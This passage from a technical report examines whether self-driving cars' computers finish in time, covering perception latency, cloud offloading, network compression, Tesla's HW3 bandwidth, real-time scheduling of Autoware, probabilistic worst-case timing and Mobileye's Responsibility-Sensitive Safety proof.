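Sharma and colleagues describe a trade-off between how early a network can recognise an obstacle and how quickly it can process the image. They calculate when the car brakes by taking the moment the obstacle first becomes recognisable and adding the time needed to process that image and, if the computer is elsewhere, to send the data back and forth. Suppose a large network takes 60 milliseconds longer than a small one but can recognise a pedestrian when less of her is visible. If that lets it use an image taken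 100 milliseconds earlier, the car brakes 40 milliseconds sooner with the large network. If the image is only 50 milliseconds earlier, the car brakes 10 milliseconds later. On an open road where both networks can recognise the pedestrian at the same moment, the car brakes 60 milliseconds sooner with the small network.

This means no single setting is best everywhere, so Weng and Yun built a network that can change resolution while driving. It uses nearly all the same weights, the numbers it learns in training, at both resolutions. Only a small set that rescales its internal signals differs, so the car need not keep two networks in memory. The car drove at reduced resolution by default, switched to full resolution within 5 metres of a traffic light, and switched back once it was more than 15 metres away.

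With delays of 50 and 100 milliseconds, switching cut red-light violations to 15, from 42 when the car always used the smaller images. With delays of 100 and 150 milliseconds, it cut them from 43 to 17. The car completed every run without a collision in both settings. Lane crossings fell from 6.7 to 5.5 per route in the first setting, but they varied so much between runs that this difference is weak evidence of an improvement.

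These results again come from 12 runs per setting, and 15 red-light violations would still be unacceptable on a real road. The simulator also gave the car its exact distance to each light. Weng and Yun suggest that a real car could use a map instead, which is plausible for permanent lights. But it would have to switch earlier, because with a delay of 100 milliseconds it can stop within 5 metres only at speeds up to about 28 km/h. A map can't show where a pedestrian will step out, so the car would need some other trigger for using full resolution beside the van.

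### Scoring the answer when it arrives

An ordinary perception test compares the network's output with the correct labels for the same image, so it ignores any change in the scene during the computation. Streaming perception tests instead compare the newest output available at each moment with the true scene at that moment.

Slow detection delays the planner's information by more than the processing time alone. Suppose a detector takes 150 milliseconds per image and starts on a new image only when it has finished the last. Each output is already 150 milliseconds old when it arrives, and it remains the newest until the next one arrives 150 milliseconds later. The planner's information is therefore between 150 and 300 milliseconds old, or 225 on average. At 50 km/h, the car travels 3.1 metres in 225 milliseconds. With a detector that takes 50 milliseconds, the information is 75 milliseconds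 old on average, and the car travels 1 metre in that time.

The slow detector might locate pedestrians more accurately within each image and score higher on the ordinary test, yet be less accurate about where they are now. A streaming test reveals this, but only for the computer it runs on. If testers measure a detector on a fast data-centre processor and the car has a slower one, they have to repeat the test with the timing of the car's processor.

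Software can correct for some of the delay by predicting how far each object has moved since the image was taken. This works well for a pedestrian who has been walking steadily for two seconds, but badly for one who has just appeared from behind a van, because the software needs several images to estimate her speed. It also fails when a pedestrian suddenly stops or turns back. Streaming tests should therefore report such cases separately, since a good average may come mostly from vehicles moving at constant speed.

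### Delays in a real fleet

*Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) is an early field study of computing delays in cars on public roads. It covered more than 200 hours and 2,000 miles of test driving over three months by cars from the robotaxi developer Pony.ai. For each set of sensor data, the researchers logged how long every software module took, how heavily it used the processors, and what was around the car.

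Perception took 74 percent of the computer's response time, and most of that was spent processing lidar data. Slow lidar processing forced a test car to brake hard several times, once when an SUV crossed a junction the car was about to enter. These proportions describe one company's software and hardware in 2019, when much of its perception software did not use machine learning, and they should not be applied to current cars.

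The study's more lasting finding is that the longest processing times typically came in heavy traffic and near-accidents, when the software had more objects to process. A computer that takes 100 milliseconds for 99 images in 100 and 500 milliseconds for the other one averages 104 milliseconds, which looks acceptable. But if the slow images come mainly from crowded streets, the computer will often be at its slowest when a pedestrian steps into the road.

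Zhao, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the usual measures, including average and maximum latency, do not show how safe a car is. The same 300-millisecond delay may be harmless behind a distant lorry but cause a collision beside the van. They proposed a score, based on published rules for keeping a safe distance, that combines the computer's response time with the car's speed, braking ability and surrounding traffic. Engineers can apply the same idea with the table above by comparing each logged delay with the time available in that situation.

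### Could a data centre do the work?

A car whose computer is too slow could send its sensor data to a data centre over a mobile network. Makers have generally avoided this for urgent decisions because connections are unreliable. Sharma and colleagues argue that this reasoning is out of date, since data centres have much faster processors and a round trip over a good network now takes only tens of milliseconds.

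In the model, the data centre is faster than the car whenever the network delay is shorter than the processing time saved. If the car takes 40 milliseconds to process an image and the data centre takes 5, the data centre is faster for any round trip shorter than 35 milliseconds.

The model then adds the time that images spend waiting for the processor. If F images arrive each second and each takes τ seconds to process, the average total time is τ/(1 − Fτ). At 20 images a second, the time rises from 40 to 200 milliseconds on board, and from 5 to 5.6 milliseconds in the data centre. The data centre is now faster if the round trip takes less than 194 milliseconds.

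Most of that advantage comes from the waiting formula, which assumes that images arrive at irregular times and that processing times vary widely. But a camera delivers an image every 50 milliseconds, and a processor that reliably takes 40 milliseconds finishes each one before the next arrives, so no image waits. Real processing times vary somewhat, especially when the processor is hot or busy, so the true limit lies between the two figures, at a point that depends on the computer.

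Sharma and colleagues conclude that the cloud can keep within safety margins more reliably than an on-board computer under some conditions, and is often the better choice. They base this on the model and on simulated emergency braking for stationary obstacles. But comparing averages leaves out the slowest replies. Suppose that 999 replies in 1,000 arrive within 30 milliseconds and the other takes a second. The average is still no more than 31 milliseconds, but at 20 images a second, a slow reply comes about every 50 seconds, and the car travels 14 metres while it waits.

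A car that relied on the data centre would still need an on-board computer fast enough to handle the pedestrian alone whenever the connection failed. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also said on an earnings call in April 2026 that the car needs no mobile or Wi-Fi connection to drive safely, according to EVwire's transcript. The data centre can still improve less urgent decisions, such as choosing a route around roadworks.

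### Shrinking a network to fit the car

Companies train networks on data-centre processors and often have to shrink them to run in a car. Engineers commonly use three techniques to do this, often in combination.

Quantisation stores each of the network's weights with less precision. A weight that uses 32 bits in training may use 8 in the car, which cuts the memory needed to a quarter. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so if the weights lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart and rounding changes each weight by up to 0.004. One such change is harmless, but the errors in millions of weights combine as a signal passes through the network.

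Pruning removes weights, or whole groups of them, that seem to contribute little. Distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Weng and Yun used a form of distillation to keep their adapted network close to the original, which served as the "teacher".

A smaller network with the same average accuracy can make different mistakes. Suppose 1 in 100 pedestrians is mostly hidden when the system must detect them, and compression raises the miss rate for these pedestrians from 1 to 5 percent without affecting the rest. A test of 10,000 pedestrians would show only about four extra misses. Pruning could plausibly have this effect because weights that matter only for rare cases contribute little on average.

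Weng and Yun's own adaptation shows how hard such changes are to detect. The original network had no collisions in six runs in a town that was new to it, while the four adapted versions had one or two each, even at full resolution. Weng and Yun describe the effect as minimal, but there were too few runs to tell. If the original and an adapted version were equally safe and had two collisions between them, both collisions would involve the adapted version 23 percent of the time.

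Engineers therefore have to test the compressed network itself, but they can reuse some of the earlier evidence. The small network's miss rate cannot exceed the large network's miss rate plus the share of pedestrians that the large network detects but the small one misses. Engineers can measure that share by running both networks on the same recordings and examining only the cases where the networks disagree, so they don't have to label the recordings first.

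Suppose the large network missed nobody in 10,000 independent labelled encounters, and the compressed network found everyone the large one found in a million unlabelled encounters. The first result puts an upper bound of 3.7 in 10,000 on the large network's miss rate, and the second adds less than 4 in a million for the compressed network. Each bound has a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, so the total holds with 95 percent confidence. The compressed network's miss rate is therefore bounded almost as tightly as the large one's. The recordings must match the roads where the car will drive and include enough mostly hidden pedestrians to reveal a problem with that group.

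If engineers try 20 compressed versions and keep one that misses nobody in the 10,000 labelled encounters, that version may have passed by luck. To allow for this, they must either double the 95% upper bound on its miss rate from 3 to 6 in 10,000 or use a fresh set of recordings for the final test.

Besides comparing outputs, engineers have to recalculate the detection thresholds and margins of error they set for the large network, because the compressed one may give different confidence scores. They also need to run the compressed network on the car's own processor, alongside all the other software, and measure its delays when the processor is hot and the street is crowded. Finally, they put those delays into closed-loop simulations and track tests, because even identical detections can lead to different driving if they arrive at different times.

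### Models that produce their answer in pieces

Vision-language-action models worsen the shortage of computing power. They take in camera images, can reason about the scene in words, and output driving commands. Developers hope the general knowledge these models learn from text and images will help with situations that are rare in driving data.

Many of them produce their output in small pieces called tokens, each of which depends on the ones before. For every token, the processor has to read essentially all of the model's weights from memory. However fast it calculates, one token therefore takes at least

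size of the model / memory bandwidth

where memory bandwidth is the amount of data that the processor can read per second. A model with a billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 1 gigabyte. At a bandwidth of 200 gigabytes a second, each token takes at least 5 milliseconds. If the model writes 100 tokens of reasoning about the van before it decides to brake, half a second passes and the car travels 7 metres.

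Designers can avoid much of this delay by having the model output the whole path at once, or by letting the model reason slowly while a smaller network handles emergencies. In the second design, the smaller network has to detect the pedestrian on its own, and the safety case depends on it. Quantisation also reduces the delay, because 4-bit weights take half as long to read as 8-bit weights.

### Tesla's Hardware 3

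Tesla decided that its cars had enough computing power for driverless operation long before it had software that could drive without supervision. Electrek (2025) quotes Tesla's claim that every car it had built since 2016 had "the hardware necessary for full self-driving capability". In 2022, a judge ordered Tesla to replace the computer in one customer's car for free so they could subscribe to Full Self-Driving (FSD), which still requires human supervision.

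Hardware 3 (HW3), the computer that Tesla introduced in 2019, is in about four million cars. On the April 2026 call, Musk said that it "simply does not have the capability to achieve Unsupervised FSD". He blamed its memory bandwidth, which he said was an eighth of that of its successor, Hardware 4 (AI4). He called bandwidth "the choke point" for models that produce their output token by token. He offered owners who had bought FSD either a discount on a newer car or a replacement computer, which would also require new cameras.

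Meanwhile, Tesla prepared a smaller version of its newer software for the old computer. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, described it on the call as "a distilled version". After its release that summer, owners reported overheating computers, according to *特斯拉v14 Lite被指烤坏HW3老电脑* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which draws on Electrek's reporting. Some cars ended automated driving until the computer cooled, and some computers failed completely. Tesla had not confirmed that the software was the cause, and cooling problems had triggered the same fault code for years. A human can take over in these cars, but a driverless car would have to come to a safe stop with whatever computing power remained.

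At Tesla's shareholder meeting in December 2026, Musk gave a new explanation for HW3's low bandwidth. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) reports that he blamed a fault in the chip's network controller, which uses a design from an outside company he did not name. Tesla had planned for HW3 to have a third of AI4's bandwidth, but the fault reduced it to an eighth. Musk did not say when Tesla discovered the fault.

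Tesla's published figures are 68 gigabytes a second for each HW3 chip and 224 for AI4, which fits the planned ratio of about three. The figure of 28 gigabytes a second that the press now gives for HW3 is not a measurement. Electrek calculated it by dividing 224 by eight. If Musk's ratio is right, a hypothetical 1-gigabyte model that produces ten tokens per decision would need at least the following times:

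| Computer | Memory bandwidth | Time for ten tokens | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| HW3 with the reported fault | 28 GB/s | 357 ms | 5.0 m |
| HW3 as published | 68 GB/s | 147 ms | 2.0 m |
| AI4 | 224 GB/s | 45 ms | 0.6 m |

The fault would therefore make a large difference to a model of this kind. Musk's account explains why HW3 is slower than planned, but Tesla has not shown that the planned speed would have been enough. An assessor could have found the shortfall by timing a realistic workload on the finished chip instead of relying on the published specification. It would have been harder in 2019 to determine how much bandwidth driverless operation needs, because that depends on software that did not exist yet.

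Tesla now makes a similar judgement about AI4. In April, Musk expected it to allow unsupervised driving at "far greater than human safety levels", and the company was already running driverless taxis in three cities. WinFuture notes that customers' own AI4 cars still need a supervising driver. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reports that Elluswamy expects this to change around the second quarter of 2027. On the same October call, Tesla skipped a question about when HW3 owners would learn whether they can get a free upgrade.

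## Can the computer be guaranteed to finish in time?

A deadline is the time by which a computation must finish for its result to be safe to use. Since the 1970s, engineers have been able to prove that a computer meets its deadlines if they know how often each program runs and its worst-case execution time (WCET), an upper bound on how long it can take on given hardware.

### Two programs on one processor

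Suppose a single processor core runs two programs, control and perception. Control runs every 30 milliseconds (ms) and takes at most 10 ms. Perception runs every 100 ms and takes at most 50 ms. Each must finish before its next run is due, and control interrupts perception whenever control is due to run.

Control therefore always finishes within 10 ms. Perception takes longest when both programs become due at the same moment. Its response time R, which includes the interruptions, is then the smallest solution of

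R = 50 + 10 × ⌈R/30⌉

where ⌈R/30⌉ is R/30 rounded up, the number of control runs that start before perception finishes. In the first 50 ms, two control runs start, which pushes the finish to 70 ms. By then a third has started, which pushes it to 80 ms. No further run starts before 80 ms, so that is the answer, and perception meets its deadline with 20 ms to spare.

A small increase in perception's WCET can use up that margin. With a WCET of 60 ms, perception finishes at 90 ms. With 61 ms, it is still running when the next control run starts at 90 ms, so it finishes at 101 ms and misses its deadline, even though the processor has spare time overall. A scheduler that always runs the program with the earliest deadline would allow perception up to 66 ms. Liu and Layland proved in 1973 that, in a case like this, such a scheduler meets every deadline as long as the programs need no more than 100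 percent of the processor's time.

### Why Autoware does not fit

*Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) compares this theory with Autoware, the open-source driving system from the Michigan tests. In its example, localisation works out the car's position by matching lidar scans to a map, with a deadline of 20 ms. Perception detects and tracks objects on a 100 ms timer. Both feed the planner, and control turns the plan into commands on a 30 ms timer. ROS 2, a common software framework for robots, passes the messages between them.

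Yano and Azumi list six timing requirements, all of which a car has to meet at once:

| Requirement | Example in Autoware |
|---|---|
| The delay from sensor to actuator has a limit | Time from the first lidar return off the pedestrian to the brake command |
| Each piece of work finishes by its deadline | Localisation finishes within 20 ms |
| Data are fresh, and combined data date from nearly the same moment | The lidar scan and camera image show the pedestrian in the same place |
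| Time limits come with a probability of exceeding them | The chance that detection takes longer than 100 ms |
| The emergency stop always gets the computing time it needs | The stop works even when perception has overloaded the computer |
| The system detects a coming missed deadline early | The car starts to respond before the brake command is overdue |

The calculation for two programs checks only that each piece of work finishes by its deadline. Yano and Azumi describe five gaps between such calculations and real driving software. Classical theory sets a deadline for each scheduled unit, but the pedestrian's safety depends on a time limit for a whole chain of units. The theory checks whether work is late, but not how old its data is. It usually covers only the main processor, while Autoware's detection network runs on a graphics processor and shares memory with other programs. It assumes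 that running times vary little, but Autoware's depend on the number of objects and lidar points. Finally, it treats safety as a separate matter, although the danger of a missed deadline depends on what the car does next.

### On time, but with old data

Autoware can publish its position estimate on time but base it on old data. In an earlier paper, *Work-in-Progress*, Yano and Azumi (2025) explain that localisation publishes a position every 20 ms, but new scan matches arrive only about every 100 ms. A filter estimates the positions in between. Even if every output is on time, the latest scan match behind it can be 100 ms old or more.

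Delays also add up along the chain. In a simplified Autoware, the lidar completes a scan every 100 ms, perception runs every 100 ms and control runs every 30 ms, without synchronisation. If a pedestrian steps out just after a scan, the next scan comes 100 ms later. That scan may wait almost another 100 ms if perception has just started on the previous one, and perception may then take 100 ms to process it. If control has just started too, it adds 30 ms of waiting and up to 30 ms of computing. The total is 360 ms, before adding the planner's delay, and a car at 50 km/h travels 5 metres in that time even though no program has missed a deadline.

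This is the chain's maximum reaction time, which *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) defines as the longest delay from an outside event to the system's response. Maximum data age is measured backward, from the car's action to the measurement that caused it. In the same example, control can finish a command based on a scan that is 330 ms old.

Much of this delay is waiting, so better scheduling can reduce it. *Message Flow Analysis with Complex Causal Links for Distributed ROS 2 Systems* (2022) traced messages through a benchmark that has Autoware's structure but replaces its computations with dummy work. Two messages took 370 ms and 571 ms from end to end. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024) found that ROS 2's default scheduler was 2.6 times slower than one built on classical theory on a path through such a benchmark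 from lidar to collision check. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) later brought the worst delay on that path below 25 ms, 63 percent less than with the default. These gains are large and require no changes to the driving software, but the benchmarks' dummy work does not take longer when the street is crowded, as real driving computations can.

Proving a limit for the real Autoware is harder. Some of its programs wait for matching messages from several sensors, some skip old messages in a queue, and localisation uses its own earlier output. In the 2025 paper, Yano and Azumi avoid these complications by dividing the graph into sections and giving each its own deadline. They rely on experience that the system operates safely if every section meets its deadline. This makes the analysis manageable, but it ignores how old the data become as they pass between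 sections, and the designer still has to choose the deadlines.

Software can also reject stale data. *Deadline Miss Early Detection Method for DAG Tasks Considering Variable Execution Time* (Toba and Azumi, 2024) gives an example in which a program produces data every 30 ms and the data expire after 60 ms. A second program that starts at 100 ms can use data stamped 60 ms, but not data stamped 0 or 30 ms. If no fresh data are available, the second program has to wait, so an age limit can cause a missed deadline.

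### Running time depends on the scene

All these calculations need a worst-case execution time for each program. In *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher*, Takano (2026) tried to establish one for the program that matches Autoware's lidar scans to the map. The program adjusts its estimate of the car's position up to 30 times. In each pass, it compares every lidar point with nearby map cells, so the amount of work depends on the shape of the surroundings.

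Takano rewrote the program with fixed limits of 2,000 points, 64 neighbouring cells per point and 31 passes, which allow at most 3,968,000 comparisons. An artificial scan reached exactly that maximum. Processing it on one core of a desktop-class processor took up to 588 ms with the rewritten program and 988 ms with Autoware's own version, but a new scan arrives every 100 ms.

Limiting a program's work does not by itself limit its running time, which also depends on the computer. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, the rewritten program did exactly the same amount of work on this scan but took 9.9 seconds. Engineers therefore need a separate time bound for each computer, and other software that shares the computer's memory can slow the program further.

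Real scans were much easier to process. Takano replayed a 57-minute drive through Istanbul on a route with a tunnel and long bridges. Autoware's version typically took about 18 ms per scan. In each run, only three or four of the 34,375 scans took more than 100 ms, and the longest took 156 ms. All of these slow scans occurred while the system was recovering its position after losing it. The replay did not include the perception and planning software that would share the computer in a car.

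A designer who assumed a worst-case execution time (WCET) of 988 ms would need a computer about ten times as fast to handle a scan that may never occur. If the designer used 156 ms plus a margin instead, a scan from another city might take longer than that.

### Probabilistic worst cases

Probabilistic worst-case execution time (WCET) is a compromise between these choices. It replaces the single maximum with a curve that gives, for each running time, an upper limit on the chance that a run takes longer. A designer can then choose a deadline that the program will miss no more often than the safety case allows.

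To estimate the curve beyond the longest run on record, engineers often use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. They pick a high threshold u, fit a standard curve to the runs above it, and extend the curve:

chance of exceeding u + y ≈ s × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here, s is the share of runs above the threshold, σ sets the scale of the excess, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes s × exp(−y/σ).

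The extension depends heavily on ξ. If 5 percent of runs exceed 60 ms and σ is 5 ms, the chance of missing a 100 ms deadline is as follows:

| Shape ξ | Chance that a run exceeds 100 ms | Frequency at ten runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | None, because the curve ends at 85 ms | Never |
| 0 | 1 in 60,000 | Every 100 minutes |
| 0.2 | 1 in 2,400 | Every 4 minutes |

In a sample of 1,000 runs, only 50 are above the threshold, so the standard error of ξ is about 0.14. This sample can barely distinguish a program that never misses the deadline from one that misses it every 4 minutes. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) also warns that assuming one shape in advance can produce unsafe estimates.

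The standard method also assumes that the runs are independent and that the test conditions match those on the road. Crowded streets violate both assumptions. A crowd stays in view for many seconds, so slow runs come in clusters, and a sample from quiet streets contains few slow runs. Even when the program processed the same scan repeatedly, Takano found a correlation of up to 0.74 between the times of nearby runs, where independent runs would have given about 0.03. Takano therefore did not extrapolate and reported only the longest times observed.

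Another method avoids choosing where the tail begins. Markov's inequality holds for any distribution of running times X and any positive power k:

chance that X ≥ b is at most (average of X^k) / b^k

A program that averages 40 ms takes 100 ms or more in at most 40 percent of runs, and averaging a higher power of the running time usually gives a much tighter limit. But a few extremely slow runs inflate these averages. For one Autoware program, the estimated time that at most one run in 1,000 should exceed was about twice the longest run observed. *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* (Toba, Yano and Azumi, 2025) replaces the power with functions that level off, which reduces the influence of extremely slow runs.

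Toba and colleagues tested this on five Autoware programs in a simulator. From 10,000 runs of each, they estimated the time that one run in 100,000 would exceed. The estimates were all 9 to 37 percent above the values in a larger sample of a million runs. However, the inequality is certain only for the true average, which a sample underestimates if it misses the slowest scenes. The larger sample took about two weeks to collect, so they could not check delays rarer than one in 100,000 runs. A program that runs ten times a second would produce a late result every 2.8 hours at that rate.

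In their 2026 survey, Yano and Azumi propose modeling the running time as an explicit function of scene properties, such as the number of objects, and treating only the remaining variation as random. Takano's measurements suggest that this can work for lidar matching. On one type of artificial scan, the longest running time was almost exactly linear in the number of lidar points, growing by about half a millisecond per point in Autoware's version. Engineers could then limit the running time by limiting the number of points, with some loss of accuracy.

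### How long would a timing test have to run?

Without a trustworthy way to extrapolate, engineers are left with counting, as with road miles. A computer that processes ten frames a second handles 36,000 in an hour. If it misses no deadline in that hour, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound at one miss in 12,000 frames, or three an hour. Lower rates take much longer to show:

| Rate of missed deadlines to rule out | Hours without a miss | Time with 1,000 computers |
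|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 125 days |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340 years |

Timing tests are cheaper than road tests because a rack of computers can replay recorded drives day and night. But replaying the same drive on a thousand computers can only show how timing varies with the hardware. It can't show how long the computation would take on a street more crowded than any in the recording.

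*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) presents a public industry benchmark of how fast automotive computers run neural networks. For driving tasks, the benchmark reports the 99.9% tail latency, which is the delay that only one frame in 1,000 exceeds. Shojaei and colleagues chose this level because a stricter one needs more samples, and they wanted a test to take about a day rather than weeks. Measuring the delay that only one frame in a million exceeds would take about 1,000 times as many frames, so a one-day test would take nearly three years.

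In one experiment on a data-centre processor, a detection network averaged 73 to 76 ms per image, within a 100 ms deadline. Its 99.9th-percentile latency was 102 to 105 ms, so it would have missed that deadline on more than one in 1,000 frames.

At ten frames a second, one late frame in 1,000 means 36 late frames an hour. The 99.9% figure does not show how late those frames are or whether several come in a row. A computer that exceeds the limit by 1 ms every 100 seconds can have the same score as one that freezes for a second. The benchmark also times individual networks, not the chain from sensor to brake. Average times for its two image networks were nearly the same on real and synthetic scenes, because the size of the image determines the amount of computation. Such networks may therefore be among the more predictable parts of the car's software, with most of the variation between scenes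 coming from the programs around them.

### Protecting the programs that matter most

If some deadlines will be missed, designers can at least decide which ones. Mixed-criticality scheduling gives each critical program two time budgets, one for normal runs and a higher one that it should never exceed. When a critical program overruns its normal budget, the system switches mode and may drop less important work.

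For example, one core might have to run a collision check and a display task every 100 ms. The check normally takes up to 30 ms but can take 70 ms, and the display takes 40 ms. Together they could need 110 ms, so a classical analysis would require a faster processor. Mixed-criticality scheduling runs the check first and drops the display for that cycle if the check has not finished after 30 ms. The check still finishes by 70 ms.

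*Probabilistic Schedulability Analysis for Mixed-Criticality DAG Tasks on Multiprocessors* (Takahashi, Yano and Azumi, 2026) reduces the reserve further. It divides a critical task into groups of small programs and reserves time for only one overrun per group, because two in the same group should be extremely rare. For a group of four programs that each normally take 25 ms and at most 100 ms, the reserve falls from 400 to 175 ms.

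The method was compared with an older analysis on computer-generated tasks, with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion per hour. For the tasks with the most parallel work, the method needed 21 to 36 percent fewer processor cores on average, depending on how the programs were connected. Only part of the saving came from using probabilities. In the group with the 21 percent saving, the older analysis needed about 118 cores, a better formula without probabilities needed 100, and the full method needed 93.

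The method assumes that overruns are independent, an assumption that also weakens the argument for redundant sensors. If two programs each run ten times a second and overrun at most once in 6 million runs, independent overruns coincide less than once in a billion hours. Engineers could show that rate with about 500 hours of testing. But if a crowded street makes the second program overrun in 1 percent of the cases where the first does, the two coincide about once in 17,000 hours. Takahashi and colleagues leave such correlations to future work.

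### Detecting a missed deadline before it happens

Toba and Azumi's method lets a car respond to a likely missed deadline before the brake command fails to arrive. It checks the clock each time a program in the chain starts. It uses the distribution of running times to calculate in advance the chance that the rest of the chain will finish by the deadline. If that chance is below a set threshold, the car can begin a safe stop.

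For example, suppose two steps remain before a deadline at 100 ms, and each takes 10 ms with a probability of 90 percent and 30 ms otherwise. Together they take 20 ms with a probability of 81 percent, 40 ms with 18 percent and 60 ms with 1 percent. A system that assumes the longest times raises the alarm if the first step starts after 40 ms. A system that requires only a 95 percent chance of finishing on time can let the first step start as late as 60 ms, because the chance is still 99 percent.

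Toba and Azumi tested the method in simulation on random program graphs modelled on Autoware. Assuming the worst case gave an average warning of 302 ms but many false alarms. A 95 percent threshold cut the warning to 198 ms, and at least 80 percent of predictions were correct at every load they tried. A 90 percent threshold cut it to 183 ms, and the share of missed deadlines that the method caught fell by up to five percent.

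The experiments had to overload the simulated computer to produce enough missed deadlines, so their results do not show how often a real car would stop unnecessarily. If a car misses one deadline in 100,000 cycles and the detector raises a false alarm in one cycle in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms for every missed deadline. At ten cycles a second, the car would begin an unnecessary stop 36 times an hour. A usable detector needs a far lower false-alarm rate, which is again hard to demonstrate with a short test.

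Stopping the car also takes computing power, and the main computer may be overloaded at the time. In the configuration that Yano and Azumi describe, Autoware keeps copies of the necessary programs on a second computer. During the stop, the car estimates its position by dead reckoning (tracking its own movement from the last known position), so it doesn't need the lidar matching whose running time Takano found so hard to bound. A short list of simpler programs on a separate computer is much closer to what classical analysis can handle.

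## Can proofs and checks during driving cover what testing misses?

A proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including those nobody has tested. Engineers can prove far more about a short emergency-stop program than about the software that normally drives the car. A check that runs during driving can respond to dangers that never came up in testing. How much testing proofs and checks can replace depends on how often the assumptions hold on the road and how often the check is right.

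### A rule for not causing crashes

In their 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye aimed for one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they gave for human drivers. They estimated that showing this on the road would take about 30 billion miles for each version of the planning software. They didn't expect simulation to solve the problem. A simulator may predict the crash rate correctly for one planner but get it wrong for the next, if the new planner occasionally behaves oddly and confuses human drivers in a way the simulator doesn't model.

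Mobileye's alternative to relying on mileage alone is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules precise enough for a proof. The aim is a car that never causes a crash. No rules can keep it out of every crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape a neighbour who swerves into it. RSS formalises five common-sense rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. Mobileye wanted the proof to replace mileage only for the planner, while perception would still need statistical evidence.

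The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a formula for the smallest safe gap:

safe gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

Here v is the car's own speed and w is the speed of the car ahead. The car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a in that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car ahead brakes at B at most. The first three terms add up to the distance the car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the car ahead covers before it stops. If the result is negative, the formula gives a safe gap of zero.

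Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². With a response time of half a second, the safe gap is 7.5 + 0.4 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 metres. With a full second, it is 42.9 metres. The extra half second adds 15.1 metres, about twice the distance the rear car covers in that time at constant speed, because the formula assumes that the rear car may accelerate during the response time.

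The proof that a car obeying this rule never hits the car ahead works by induction, moving from one safe moment to the next.

1. The car starts driving only when the gap is safe.
2. While the gap stays safe there is no collision, because the gap must become unsafe before it can shrink to nothing.
3. When the gap becomes unsafe, the car has ρ seconds to respond. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula leaves enough room for this manoeuvre, even if the car ahead brakes at B until it stops.
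4. The car is now back at a safe moment, or it has stopped and must wait for one before it moves. The argument then repeats.

The planner can therefore stay safe by checking each nearby road user separately, working out the limit that each one places on its acceleration, and obeying the strictest. This takes little computing because the planner does not have to search through possible futures. The paper extends the argument to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and proves that there would be no collisions if everybody followed the rules.

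*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, separates safety from responsibility. For cars in a single lane, the absence of collisions is a theorem. The claim that the car has also met its responsibilities rests on an informal argument, because the model's five principles have no formal definition.

### What the proof assumes

Someone has to measure or assume every quantity in the formula. A car that keeps a gap of exactly 27.8 metres in the example can still crash if one of the values is wrong:

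| What is actually true | Missing distance | Worst-case impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| The car takes 1 second to respond instead of half a second | 15.1 m | 40 km/h |
| The car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 11.3 m | 30 km/h |
| Perception overestimates the gap by 5 metres | 5.0 m | 23 km/h |
| The car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 2.8 m | 17 km/h |

Engineers can use timing analysis to find an upper bound on the response time, and labelled recordings to find one on the perception error. But if they are only 95 percent confident in those bounds, a safety proof that relies on them can't make them more confident than that in its conclusion.

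A self-driving car cannot measure how hard the car ahead can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the induction fails if that car brakes harder than assumed. Assuming unlimited braking would remove the problem, but the self-driving car would then have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. In the example, the gap would grow to 41.9 metres, which they consider incompatible with normal traffic.

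*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined these assumptions. Intel, which was Mobileye's parent company and Weast's employer, funded the project. A car's braking depends on its tyres, the slope, the temperature of its brakes and the patch of road under each wheel. In a curve, the tyres use some of their grip for turning and have less left for braking. Two cars on the same road can also have different grip, for example if the one ahead brakes on a cleared track through the snow and the one behind is slightly to the side, on ice.

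For two cars at 90 km/h, the calculated safe gap was about 40 metres with good grip. It rose to 727 metres if the car behind was on ice and the car ahead had excellent grip, and fell to 1.4 metres if those conditions were swapped. A car that always allowed for the worst case would be useless on a dry road, but assuming good grip would be dangerous on ice.

Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the original formula does not account for. Its proof assumes that the car behind brakes less strongly than the car ahead, so the gap is smallest once both have stopped. Suppose the car behind can brake at 8 m/s² and the car ahead at only 4, with the other values as before. The formula gives a safe gap of zero because the car behind needs less distance to stop. But the car behind is still accelerating when the car ahead starts to brake, and it closes in by 2.4 metres before its stronger braking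 takes effect. They added a second formula for such cases.

To handle variable grip, they propose dividing the ODD into many small domains, such as flat dry roads or hills with possible ice, and proving a safe gap for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified its domain. They admit that this may seem only to shift the uncertainty, but it has the practical advantage that engineers can test the worst case of each small domain on a track. The probability of choosing the wrong domain still has to come from data.

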